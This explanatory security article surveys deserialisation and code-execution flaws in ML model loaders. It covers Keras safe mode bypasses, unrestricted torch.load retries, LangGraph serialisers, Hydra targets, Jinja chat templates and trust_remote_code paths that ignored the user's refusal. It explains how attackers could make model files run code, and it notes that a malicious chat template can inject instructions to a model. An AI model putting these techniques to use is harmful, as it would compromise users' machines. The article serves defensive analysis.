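Keras's load_model function reads both the current .keras format and the legacy HDF5 format, whose files end in .h5 or .hdf5. Files in either format can contain Lambda layers, which wrap a Python function written by the model's author. Keras can save that function in the file as compiled Python code. The safe_mode option, on by default, is meant to block such code.

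GitHub's *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (2025) describes CVE-2025-9905, a flaw in Keras versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2. The load_model method sent any file whose name ended in .h5 or .hdf5 to a separate legacy loader. It passed on two other options but left out safe_mode, which the legacy loader had no code to apply anyway. Setting safe_mode=True therefore had no effect when loading an HDF5 file.

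For convenience, Keras had a single function that could open any Keras model, old or new. The documentation said that safe_mode applied only to the newer format, so in a narrow sense the function worked as described. But it was wrong to assume that people who set a safety option know which files it covers. The person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen with a file in the older HDF5 format. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

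That test was small and informal, but a survey by Digregorio and colleagues also shows how much people rely on the option. They showed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models two Keras loading calls that differed only in safe_mode. Of these, 44 were concerned about arbitrary code execution when the option was off, but only 8 were when it was on.

Google's security team no longer treated safe_mode as a security boundary and declined to handle the report, but the Keras maintainers accepted it. In version 3.11.3, load_model passes safe_mode to the legacy loader, which limits Lambda layers in the same way as the loader for .keras files does.

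### Asking permission or extending the protection

The Keras report had proposed a different fix, raising an error whenever someone loaded an HDF5 file with safe_mode=True. The report described the effect on compatibility as minor, which seems optimistic. Because safe_mode is on by default, users would have had to turn it off to load any HDF5 file, even one without Lambda layers, and many would have learned to write safe_mode=False out of habit. The maintainers' fix affects far fewer people, since only files with embedded code now need the option off.

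Skops could not easily have done the same. Its checks work on the JSON description in a .skops file, and a joblib file doesn't have one. To protect users loading joblib files, the maintainers would have needed a restricted unpickler, which has the problems of approved lists. Instead, they require users to give permission by setting allow_pickle. This is less work and makes the risk visible, but users who set it have no protection from a malicious pickle file. Keras users with old files keep some protection, but the Keras maintainers must maintain checks in two loaders.

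Digregorio and colleagues recommend that developers make users turn on insecure legacy options explicitly wherever possible. They link the problem to slow upgrades. After the release of Keras 3.9.0, which contained important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most of the newer 3.x releases. They acknowledge that downloads are only a rough guide to use, but maintainers who see such numbers have a reason to keep supporting the legacy options.

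### Retrying torch.load without the restriction

Libraries built on PyTorch sometimes need to load objects that aren't on its approved list. Flair's maintainers solved this by turning off the restricted loader for every file. Another approach is to turn it off only for the files it rejects. This gives an attacker the same opportunity, although it looks more careful.

Version 1.12.0 of Stanza, a Stanford library for analysing text in many languages, first called torch.load with weights_only=True, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54499* (2026). If PyTorch raised an unpickling error, Stanza loaded the same file again with weights_only=False. One unapproved name in the file was enough to cause the error. Kodem's *CVE-2026-54499* points out that this error was itself the safety mechanism. An attacker still had to get a file onto the victim's machine, for example through a compromised model repository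 or a shared folder of models.

PyTorch's own error message suggests loading the file again without the restriction, which may have encouraged this sort of code. A person who reads the message can at least check where the file came from before trying again, whereas retry code loads the file without that check.

OSV's *Stanza* (2026) gives 1.12.2 as the fixed version. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-54499* recommends that people who maintain their own copies of the code remove the retry from all six affected loaders, or approve only the NumPy number types that older files need. If they only remove the retry, some older files won't load until someone exports them again.

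PyTorch Geometric, a library for neural networks on graphs, contains the same retry but warns the user first. The warning can include the name of the PyTorch function that would approve the missing item. The fallback is still fail-open, because the library then loads the file without restriction before anyone could have read the warning. On a server, quite possibly nobody will ever read it.

A proposed change, still open in April 2026, would let developers pass weights_only=True to get an error instead of a retry. Developers who don't set the option would keep the fallback for now and see a notice that a future release will remove it. PyTorch phased in a similar change to torch.load, and users of the old default stayed exposed until it changed.

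### LangGraph: choosing the format when saving

The attacker doesn't always have to supply the file. LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents and similar applications, saves their state in checkpoints so that they can resume later. Its default serialiser, the component that turns objects into bytes and back, tries msgpack, a compact binary format, first. According to GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025), msgpack failed if the state contained certain invalid Unicode characters, and the serialiser then saved the state in a JSON-based format instead.

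The JSON format was the more dangerous of the two. To restore custom objects, its loader accepted records that named a Python function or class along with arguments, and it called whatever the record named, so loading JSON data could run code. An application that stored text from its users could save an attacker's record in a checkpoint and run it the next time it loaded that checkpoint. A rule against loading files from untrusted sources would not have helped, because the application wrote the checkpoint itself.

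GitHub published its advisory on the flaw, CVE-2025-64439, in November 2025. Version 3.0.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package fixed it by restricting the JSON loader to approved classes, which protects people with existing JSON checkpoints, and by deprecating saving in that format, which is meant to get rid of the fallback.

A second fallback remained in LangGraph's cache, which stores results so that the application needn't compute them again. According to GitHub's *LangGraph* (2026), the cache by default saved values with pickle if msgpack failed. Each value was stored with a label giving its format, and the loader followed the label. An attacker who could write to the cache could therefore add a value labelled as pickle, and the loader would accept it even if msgpack had never failed.

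This attack works under much narrower conditions than the checkpoint flaw. It is possible only if developers turn caching on, select the steps of the application that use it, and leave the cache writable by the attacker, perhaps on a shared server with no password. Version 4.0.0 turned the pickle fallback off by default.

The maintainers later changed the JSON loader again, limiting it to building objects through the class's own constructor, according to Positive Technologies' advisory *PT-2026-59230* (July 2026). Before that, the loader could skip validation if an application's data structures had changed since it saved the checkpoint. Some checkpoints from before October 2025 relied on this and now load as plain dictionaries where the application expects objects. The change was a precaution, since LangGraph's developers knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

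### Falling back from one weights file to another

A library can also fall back before it opens any file. Version 4 of Hugging Face's Transformers looked for safetensors weights in a repository and used the pickle file if there were none, unless the user had set an option requiring safetensors. An attacker who publishes a repository can therefore trigger the fallback by leaving out the safetensors version.

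The fallback was intentional, because many people still download models that exist only as pickle files. How much protection the user loses depends on whether the library opens the pickle file with PyTorch's restricted loader or the ordinary unpickler.

### When a fallback is safe

Official records help only a little in judging these cases. GitHub classifies the Skops and LangGraph flaws under CWE-502 (deserialisation of untrusted data) and the Keras flaw under CWE-913 (poor control over code that a program manages while running). It lists none of them under CWE-636, the entry that best fits a silent fallback. PyTorch Geometric and Stanza had nearly the same code, but one project treated it as a feature to phase out and the other as a vulnerability.

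| Fallback | Status | Current or latest known behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Skops: other formats to joblib | Flaw, CVE-2025-54886 | Error unless the user permits pickle |
| Keras: HDF5 without safe mode | Flaw, CVE-2025-9905 | Safe mode limits Lambda layers in both formats |
| Stanza: unrestricted retry | Flaw, CVE-2026-54499 | Fixed in 1.12.2 |
| LangGraph checkpoints: msgpack to JSON | Flaw, CVE-2025-64439 | JSON loader restricted, saving in JSON deprecated |
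| LangGraph cache: msgpack to pickle | Flaw, CVE-2026-27794 | Off by default |
| PyTorch Geometric: unrestricted retry | Intended, with a warning | Unchanged as of April 2026 |
| Transformers 4: safetensors to pickle | Intended | Users can require safetensors |

A more useful test is whether the fallback enforces every guarantee of the first loader. Keras now passes for Lambda layers because it applies the same limits to the old format as to the new one. Stanza 1.12.0 failed, and PyTorch Geometric's retry also fails because it issues a warning without enforcing the guarantees. Falling back from safetensors to PyTorch's restricted loader fails too, though it gives up less protection. The repaired Skops has no automatic fallback to test, and a user who allows pickle has at least chosen to give up the protection.

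The test compares two paths, so it can't show that the first one is safe. In March 2026, GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) disclosed that msgpack, LangGraph's preferred format, could also rebuild objects of arbitrary types. An attacker would need write access to the stored checkpoints, and the developers again knew of no attacks. They added a strict mode that rebuilds only approved types, but left it off by default. Without it, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type but still rebuilds the object.

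A safe fallback can become unsafe later if the maintainers strengthen one path and forget the other. Each .skops file contains a protocol number for its format version, which determines the code that checks the file and rebuilds the model. If the maintainers fixed a check only in the newest version, an attacker could avoid the fix by writing an older number into the file. Since version 0.15, skops's developer notes have required maintainers to copy every such fix to all older loaders.

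## Model descriptions that name the code to run

Keras and skops each replaced pickle with a JSON description of the model, and their fallbacks were dangerous because they bypassed the checks on that description. But four of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues reported in the two libraries were in how they handled the descriptions. Although JSON contains no instructions, these descriptions name classes and functions for the loader to find and call, so whoever writes the file still chooses which code runs.

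### Looking up a layer by name

This is a simplified, harmless description of a Keras layer with 64 units:

```json
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "config": {"name": "hidden", "units": 64}
}
```

In a Keras model description, "module" is the path of a Python module, "class_name" is a class name exactly as it appears in the source code, and "config" holds the settings, according to *Serialization utilities* in the official Keras documentation. A fourth entry, "registered_name", identifies classes that users have written and registered with Keras. An abridged copy of the Keras 3.10 source code on snappify, a code-sharing site, shows how the loader starts processing such a description.

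| Step | What the loader does | Result for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns plain values, such as numbers, unchanged | Not a plain value, so loading continues |
| 2 | Reads the module and class name | keras.layers and Dense |
| 3 | Imports the module and finds the named item in it | The Dense class |
| 4 | Builds an object from the class and the settings | A layer with 64 units |

Step 3 does the same job as pickle's GLOBAL instruction, and step 4 does the same job as REDUCE. Another copy on snappify shows that the Keras 3.8 loader imported whatever module the description named if it hadn't found the class another way. An attacker could therefore choose from all the Python code installed on the victim's machine, most of which has nothing to do with models.

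### What safe mode blocked

The Keras developers had first dealt with a more obvious danger, Lambda layers that contain Python code. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) how an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it. Keras versions before 2.13 ran the code. Since version 2.13, safe mode has blocked it in .keras files.

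Google wanted to treat the older behaviour as already documented, not as a vulnerability. TensorFlow's security policy warned that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. CERT/CC still published CVE-2024-3660 to give users a reason to upgrade. It added in its notice that many newcomers may not know about the warning and may assume that a model loaded with a trusted library runs only code from that library.

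Keras's safe mode looked for code inside the file but did not limit which code outside the file a description could name. Digregorio and colleagues used this gap in CVE-2025-1550, the first CVE to show a weakness in safe mode. The description was supposed to name a layer class, but the loader also accepted an ordinary function without further checks. A Keras description also records how the output of one layer becomes the input of the next, and an attacker could use these connections to supply the function's arguments. The function then ran while Keras was still building the model.

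Version 3.9 fixed the flaw with a list of permitted modules. Before importing a module, the loader checked that the first part of its name matched one of four Keras packages: keras, keras_hub, keras_cv or keras_nlp. For people who couldn't upgrade, the advisory in CIRCL's *ghsa-48g7-3x6r-xfhp* (2025) recommended loading only models from trusted sources and archives created with Keras. The second condition is hard to check, since an attacker can start with a genuine Keras archive and edit its config.json.

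### Permitted functions put to other uses

The new list permitted whole packages, and Keras contains much more than layers, such as utilities for downloading files and changing settings. A Lambda layer can also refer to an existing function by name instead of containing code. Safe mode allowed such a layer, and the list of modules allowed any Keras function.

OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes the first result, CVE-2025-8747, which Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog discovered. A model description could call a Keras download function with an address and destination the attacker chose. This let the attacker overwrite files on the victim's machine, which is often enough to take control of it. Keras ran only its own code here, so the assumption that CERT/CC attributed to newcomers was correct, but it didn't protect them.

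GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes the second, more direct vulnerability, in which a model description could call the Keras function that turns safe mode off for the rest of the program. Because the loader reads a description in order, an attacker could put that call before a Lambda layer with embedded code, and safe mode would be off by the time the loader reached the layer. This could happen even if the user had set safe_mode=True when loading the file.

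Kellas and colleagues left open whether an attacker could misuse the functions on a restricted pickle loader's approved list. Attackers could misuse approved functions in Keras, but its list was far broader than PyTorch's, and a list that approves entire packages gives little protection.

Polkovnichenko suggested three fixes: an option to refuse all Lambda layers, an audit of the four packages to find and block dangerous functions, and a list of permitted functions that each user could set. In version 3.11.0, the maintainers instead required anything the loader takes from an imported module to belong to KerasSaveable, the base type for parts of a model that Keras can save. They also blocked several utilities by name and made the loader enforce safe mode before it reads anything in the description.

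The type check is the more valuable change because it also rejects any utility that the maintainers add later and forget to consider. But Google's security team stopped treating safe mode as a security boundary because of these flaws. In a private exchange that Digregorio and colleagues reproduce, the team wrote that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible".

### Layers that open other files

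Later flaws support Google's pessimism to some extent. The type check confirms that an item is a real part of a Keras model, but some real Keras layers load other model formats, which have their own dangers. One such layer, TorchModuleWrapper, lets a Keras model contain part of a PyTorch model. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025) reports that in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, a file containing this layer could run code even with safe mode on. Version 3.11.3 fixed the flaw.

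Another is TFSMLayer, which runs a TensorFlow SavedModel as a layer. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*, a .keras file could give the path of an outside SavedModel, and Keras 3.13.0 would load it without checking whether safe mode was on. An attacker's code in that SavedModel then ran when the victim used the model to make a prediction. Keras has refused to load this layer since version 3.13.2 unless the user turns safe mode off, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*. The same release also blocks links in HDF5 files that direct the loader to data in other files on the machine.

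Two more flaws followed in July 2026, both affecting programs that had not set safe mode on or off. The main loading function, load_model, has safe mode on by default, but the setting could be empty in functions that rebuild a layer from its description or copy an existing model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) explains that in the first flaw, CVE-2026-12481, the code treated an empty setting as if the user had turned safe mode off. The table shows what happened to a Lambda layer with embedded code when nothing else in the program had set safe mode.

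| safe_mode setting | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| True | Refused | Refused |
| Not set | Loaded | Refused |
| False | Loaded | Loaded |

The cause was one line of Python that failed open. Version 3.15.0 replaced it with code that fails closed by treating every value except an explicit False as safe mode. The security company Corgea reproduces the original and the replacement. Corgea lists only versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 as affected, but OSV also lists earlier versions and a separate fix in 3.12.3. The wider range is more credible, because the maintainers would have had little reason to fix the 3.12 series if it had been unaffected.

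The other July flaw combined the last two problems. When a program rebuilt a TorchModuleWrapper without setting safe mode, Keras passed its PyTorch data to torch.load with weights_only=False. *CVE-2026-12484* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the flaw to July 19. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) contradicts itself about version 3.15.0, which its text describes as vulnerable but its version list gives as the fixed version. Until that is settled, it would be safer for developers who call these functions directly to set safe mode themselves.

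Safe mode has a narrow purpose, even with every fix in place. According to the Keras documentation, it protects against code stored in the model file but does not isolate the loader from the rest of the Python environment.

### Skops: checking one field and using another

The developers of skops chose a stricter design from the start, in which users approve individual types instead of whole packages. A .skops file describes the model as a tree of nodes. Before loading the file, the user can list its untrusted types, review them, and pass the approved ones to the loader.

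This works only if the names on the list are the ones the loader later uses, which wasn't true for two kinds of node. A MethodNode fetches a method or other attribute from an object that the loader has already rebuilt. An OperatorFuncNode calls a function from Python's operator module, which provides operations such as addition as functions.

| Node | What skops checked | What decided the outcome | Fix in version 0.12.0 |
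|---|---|---|---|
| MethodNode (CVE-2025-54413) | The module and class that the file gave for the object | A separate field with the attribute's name | The module and class must match the real object, and the user also sees the attribute's name |
| OperatorFuncNode (CVE-2025-54412) | The module and class names joined together | The class name alone, looked up in the operator module | The module name must be "operator" |

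In the first case, Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader never used the module and class names after the check, so an attacker could write any harmless type there, such as Python's integer type. The attribute name went unchecked and could lead from an ordinary object to Python's internals. By chaining several such nodes, an attacker could reach functions that run code.

In the second case, the attacker could add a safe-looking module name that the loader later ignored. The operator module has harmless functions such as addition, but some of its functions call any other function they are given.

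Both flaws also made the user's review ineffective. Someone who read the list carefully would have seen "int" and rightly approved it based on what skops showed. The fixes make the list accurate but longer, and users now have to judge attributes as well as types. A data scientist may reasonably not know whether fetching a particular attribute is safe.

### Hydra: any target at all

Many machine-learning projects use Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, to assemble complicated models. Its instantiate function reads a class name from the configuration's "_target_" entry and passes the remaining entries to that class as arguments. A researcher can replace one component with another by editing a text file instead of the program.

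Hydra lets the target be a class or anything else Python can call, including built-in functions that run code. That is harmless while researchers write their own configuration files. But Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries that passed a downloaded model's configuration to `instantiate`. The libraries' developers needed the function only to create instances of their own classes with simple arguments, and appear to have overlooked what else it could call.

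| Library | Purpose | Weights | Where the target's name came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Building many kinds of AI model | PyTorch file or safetensors | A YAML file packed with the weights |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasting from time series | Safetensors only | config.json in the model's repository |
| FlexTok (Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university) | Encoding images for AI models | Safetensors only | config.json, or metadata inside the safetensors file |

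Uni2TS and FlexTok are more instructive because their developers had already adopted the data-only format for weights. Uni2TS also used a standard Hugging Face wrapper, which reads settings from config.json and passes them to the model's class. The wrapper lets a library register its own function for decoding a particular setting, and Uni2TS registered one that invoked Hydra.

FlexTok could read its configuration from the metadata in a safetensors file. This metadata is only labelled text, and safetensors' own loader just returns it. FlexTok parsed the text into lists and dictionaries with a Python function that can't run code, then passed the result to Hydra, which can. Safetensors' own loader still treats the file only as data, but that protection doesn't extend to a second library that treats some of the text as the name of a function to call.

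In NeMo, a model's weights were better protected than its description. A .nemo file can contain pickle data, but PyTorch's approved list should stop that data from running arbitrary code. Nothing checked the YAML description stored next to it, and Unit 42 thinks the flaw had existed since at least 2020. By January 2026, Hugging Face had over 700 models in NeMo's format, including some of the most popular on the site.

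Palo Alto Networks informed the developers in April 2025. NVIDIA's fix, in NeMo 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304), is the most thorough that Unit 42 describes. NeMo now searches the whole configuration for targets, including those nested inside the arguments of others, and checks that each name begins with an approved package. It then imports the target and checks its type and the module it really belongs to. The second check is necessary because Python code can often reach the same function under several names. For instance, a module that imports a standard library also makes that library available under the module's own name.

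On July 31, 2025, Salesforce released a fix for Uni2TS (CVE-2026-22584) that added an approved list of modules and strict validation. The FlexTok researchers had updated their code in June. It now reads the configuration as YAML and lets Hydra build only classes on an approved list. The researchers also warn users in the documentation to load models only from trusted sources.

Hydra's developers added a warning to the documentation and wrote a list of blocked functions, though as of January 2026 the list had not appeared in a release. Hydra checks names against the list before importing anything, so a blocked function gets through under a second name, and the developers say in the documentation that nobody should rely on the list alone. A general-purpose library like Hydra can hardly do much better by default, because its developers, unlike NeMo's, can't know which classes a given project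 needs.

By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. It counted more than a hundred Python libraries behind models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. That figure is a poor guide to how many are vulnerable, because a project that uses Hydra only for its own training runs does not have this problem. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells a scanner for this kind of threat, which is another reason not to treat the figure as a count of vulnerable libraries.

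### Chat templates

Language models come with a chat template, a description that is explicitly a program. It joins the messages of a conversation into the one continuous text that the model receives, following the layout used in the model's training. Because layouts differ between models, authors publish the template with the model, usually among the tokenizer's configuration files.

Chat templates are written in Jinja, a template language for Python that web developers use to fill in pages. A simple chat template loops through the messages. For each one, it writes a marker with the speaker's role, then the text, then a marker that closes the turn. Longer templates also contain conditions, for example to add descriptions of the tools a model may use.

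The harm a malicious template can do depends on how the application renders it. Jinja expressions can read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods. In an ordinary, unsandboxed Jinja environment, an expression can start from a harmless string and move through Python's internals to functions that run commands, much like the chained nodes in skops. In a sandboxed environment, Jinja checks each attribute and call while the template runs, and blocks those that lead to the internals. Hugging Face's Transformers library renders chat templates in a stricter sandbox, which also stops them from changing the lists and dictionaries they receive.

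The developers of llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running language models on ordinary computers, originally used the unsandboxed environment. The package read the template from the metadata of a GGUF file, a format that stores a model's weights and settings together. People chose these files for their weights, but the templates could run commands on their machines. In May 2024, version 0.2.72 fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by switching to the stricter sandbox. Ordinary templates need only loops, conditions and text, so the fix restricted honest authors very little.

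CERT/CC advises that framework developers who want to allow embedded code should restrict it, for instance by permitting only a safe subset of the language or running the code in a sandbox. Sandboxed chat templates do roughly that, but the sandbox has been flawed, and Jinja's maintainers fixed sandbox escapes in versions 3.1.5 and 3.1.6. A sandbox also doesn't control the text a template produces, so a malicious template can still insert extra instructions to the model into the conversation.

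### Expressiveness and checking

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a more expressive model description gives attackers more ways to exploit it, whatever its file format. The fixes in Keras and skops support this conclusion, since nearly all either added a missing check or restricted what a description could specify. The number of known flaws is a less reliable guide to risk. Before their study, the .keras format and safe mode had no CVEs, and skops had only one. They found new flaws by reading the source code, which suggests that few people had looked.

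The safest design in these cases is also the least flexible. Unit 42 notes that for models that use the classes in Hugging Face's core libraries, the library takes only simple values from config.json and passes them to a fixed set of classes. A model's author can specify 12 layers or 48, but can't introduce a new function. The loader still has to check that the numbers are sensible, which is much easier than judging the safety of every function in a Python installation.

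An ONNX file can arrange operations into any network its author likes, but the operations come from a limited set, which developers can extend only through external libraries. Scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving a model. However, many scikit-learn models can't be converted, and those that can lose their original Python object. Converted models can still make predictions, but anyone who wants to continue training them needs a more expressive format and a loader that does more checking.

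## The trust_remote_code setting and the paths that ignored it

A library's fixed set of classes doesn't cover a model with a new design. Older neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Newer models often have new components, such as an attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another) or a way of representing word order. A configuration file can name such a component but can't define it, so developers also ship the Python code to save every user from having to rewrite it.

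### What the setting promises

Transformers finds a custom model's code through the model's config.json. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains that this file contains an entry named auto_map, which pairs the library's general loading classes, such as AutoModel, with classes in the repository's own Python files. When a user loads the model, Transformers downloads the Python file that contains the matching class and imports it, which runs the file's code.

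The trust_remote_code setting, which controls this import, is off by default, and a custom model doesn't load until the user gives permission. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises turning it on only for repositories "you trust and in which you have read the code". Few users are likely to read the code for every model they try. Hugging Face's *Loading models* suggests requesting a specific commit (a saved version of the repository), because the author could change the code after the user has read it.

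Someone who leaves the setting off can reasonably expect Transformers to build the model from its own classes and run none of the repository's Python files. The setting doesn't cover instructions inside a pickle weights file, which the restricted loader handles. Within that limit it is a fail-closed default, and people rely on it. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, a post by the security company Pluto Security, notes that organisations write policies around the setting and that automated tools search code for places that turn it on.

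### How many models ship code

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted repositories with custom code on five model hubs. They included a repository if it was tagged "custom_code" or contained a Python file with a name that libraries import during loading. They included all of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models with its own loading library.

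| Hub | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The repositories with custom code add up to about 46,000, but the number of distinct models is probably lower. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its repositories in August 2024, after it introduced a feature for copying repositories from other hubs in bulk. The count is based on file names, so it also includes some repositories that don't need their code. One of the names is `__init__.py`, often an empty file that marks a folder as a Python package.

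Siddiq and colleagues' figure of 1.74% is a share of repositories, not downloads, so it may understate how many people need trust_remote_code. Their example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. Almost two-thirds of the custom-code models on Hugging Face generate text. The number of new custom-code models rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peaks to releases such as DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Qwen3, though their only evidence is that the dates match.

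The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. Siddiq and colleagues traced which of them the loading code could reach, directly or through other files, and kept 67,009. They then ran four analysis tools, with these results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | Use of Python's assert statement (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used in PyTorch code (42%) |
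| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Possible timing attack against a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D file format (83%) |

The most common findings are mostly harmless. Bandit flags assert statements, which programmers routinely use to stop a program when a condition is false. It also reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords, but it flags text assigned to any variable with "token" in its name, and tokenizer code has many such variables. CodeQL's timing alerts may have a similar cause. Semgrep's less frequent findings deserve more attention, since 1,557 involved pickle in PyTorch code and 494 involved eval, a Python function that runs text as code.

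Even those flaws matter less than they would in ordinary software. A user who allows a repository's code has already let its author run commands, so a flaw in that code adds nothing to what the author can do. Such a flaw helps a third party, such as someone who sends text to a service built on the model. Another Bandit finding weakens the advice to request a specific commit. In 3,803 places, the code downloaded something from Hugging Face without specifying a version, so a user who reads the code and pins its commit can still receive different files the next day.

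The study did not establish that any of the code was malicious. YARA searches files for patterns associated with malware, but most of its matches were signatures of file formats or virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues describe the matches in their results as indicators, not clear evidence of malware, but call them "malicious code" in their conclusion. Four scanners of the kind used to check uploaded models also found nothing in the code that runs during loading. Those scanners mainly examine model files, so this is weak evidence that the code is clean.

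Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face to learn what developers thought of the setting. Some developers believed turning it on only allowed the library to read metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version of the repository, or assumed it worked the same way for every model and framework. Because the sample included only people who were already discussing the setting, the study can't show how common these misunderstandings are among users in general.

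Many of the complaints were about models that failed to load even though the developer had given permission. Transformers and the tools built on it load models through several layers of functions, and some layers didn't pass the setting on to the next. Those developers noticed because their models didn't work. In 2026, security researchers reported cases in which a developer's refusal wasn't passed on either.

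### A private field read from the configuration

Pluto Security found that a model could run code through config.json even when trust_remote_code was off. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, involved kernels, small programs that carry out one operation quickly on a graphics processor. Since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels for the attention mechanism from the Hugging Face Hub. These kernels come as Python packages, so loading one imports Python code.

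| Step | What Transformers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copied every entry in config.json to its configuration object | A list of permitted entries |
| 2 | Let one entry overwrite a private field that selects the attention mechanism | A check on the private field |
| 3 | Treated any value that looked like a repository name as a kernel to download | A check on who had published the kernel |
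| 4 | Downloaded the package and imported its code | A check of trust_remote_code |

The developers had partly anticipated the second step. The attention setting has a public field, which users can set, and a private field for the library's internal use. When Transformers read a configuration, it replaced the value in the public field with the user's choice. When it saved a configuration, it removed the private field. But it did not remove the private field when it read a file that someone else had written, and the kernel loader used that field.

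The trust_remote_code setting did not apply to kernel downloads, perhaps because no one would have called them a model's custom code. An ordinary loading call could still run a stranger's Python code on the user's machine without a warning.

Transformers 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixed the flaw with two changes. The library now ignores the private attention field and one similar field when it reads a configuration. It also requires trust_remote_code=True for any kernel that doesn't come from kernels-community, an official Hugging Face organisation. Pluto Security criticises the first change because it lists forbidden fields instead of permitted ones. The second gives more protection because it applies however the kernel's name reached the loader. It does make a small exception to the setting, as kernels from kernels-community can still run with the setting off.

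NVD's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists all versions of Transformers before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers that have the optional kernels package. The narrower range is more credible because Pluto Security found the flaw and traced it to an August 2025 clean-up of the kernel-loading code, while NVD took its text from huntr, the platform that handled the report. The kernels package is not rare, though, because installing Transformers with all its optional components includes it.

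Pluto Security gives no example of an attack that used the flaw, but it cites a malicious Hugging Face repository that was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours. Those downloads don't measure the number of victims, because people also had to run a script from the repository, whereas with CVE-2026-4372 loading the model would have been enough.

### Permission taken from the model's own file

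The next flaw in Transformers was simpler and involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue depends on a second model to find the points, so its configuration describes both models, and Transformers loads the second while setting up the first.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that LightGlue's configuration class read a value for trust_remote_code from config.json and used it for the second model. If a user passed trust_remote_code=False, the library applied that setting only to LightGlue itself, so whoever wrote the file could still allow remote code for the second model.

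The field probably began as a convenience. An author who used a custom point-finding model could record that it needed its own code, so that other people could load the pair without having to diagnose a failure. But while the author knows whether the model needs code, permission to run that code has to come from the owner of the computer, and the configuration stored both as one value.

Version 5.5.0 fixed the flaw. Anyone who had upgraded to 5.3.0 because of CVE-2026-4372 was still exposed to this one.

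### Permission written into the code

vLLM is a popular serving engine, a program that loads a language model once and then answers requests from many users. It has its own trust-remote-code option, which it is supposed to pass to Transformers. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes two places where it passed a fixed True instead. One loaded the vision component of NVIDIA's Nemotron VL, and the other loaded the image processor of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Even if an operator explicitly turned the option off, these two calls would still allow remote code.

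This flaw, CVE-2026-27893, affected versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 and was fixed in 0.18.0. The advisory recommends using the operator's setting in both places and raising a clear error if a component needs code that the operator hasn't allowed.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a hard-coded True for the same two models with the same effect, so the two CVE numbers appear to refer to one flaw. People who track vulnerabilities by number may therefore think that a second problem remains after the upgrade. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in two of its AI products, says the flaw primarily affects installations that load these two models. Operators of other models may also be at risk, because the configuration file names the model's architecture. An attacker could presumably label a repository as one of the two, even if its page on the hub described a different model.

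LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models, gave users no option to refuse remote code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) reports that LMDeploy passed trust_remote_code=True to Transformers at several points while preparing a model, so every user allowed remote code, whether they knew it or not. By the earlier distinction, this was an insecure default that users couldn't change, whereas vLLM had an implementation bug, because its option to refuse remote code didn't work.

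A second record, GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), covers much the same code. It includes an unusual revision in which the reporter withdraws the suggestion of a network or supply-chain attack, because LMDeploy loads the model the user chose. The remaining danger is that someone following a tutorial mistypes a repository's name and runs a stranger's code. The same mistake should end in an error with vLLM, Hugging Face's serving engine TGI or Transformers. The reporter proposed a severity of 5.5 out of 10, but the published records still give 7.8.

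The lower score seems more accurate, since an attack depends on a user or operator pointing LMDeploy at the wrong repository. It would be too low for a service that lets its customers choose the model, because the person who picks the repository doesn't own the machine.

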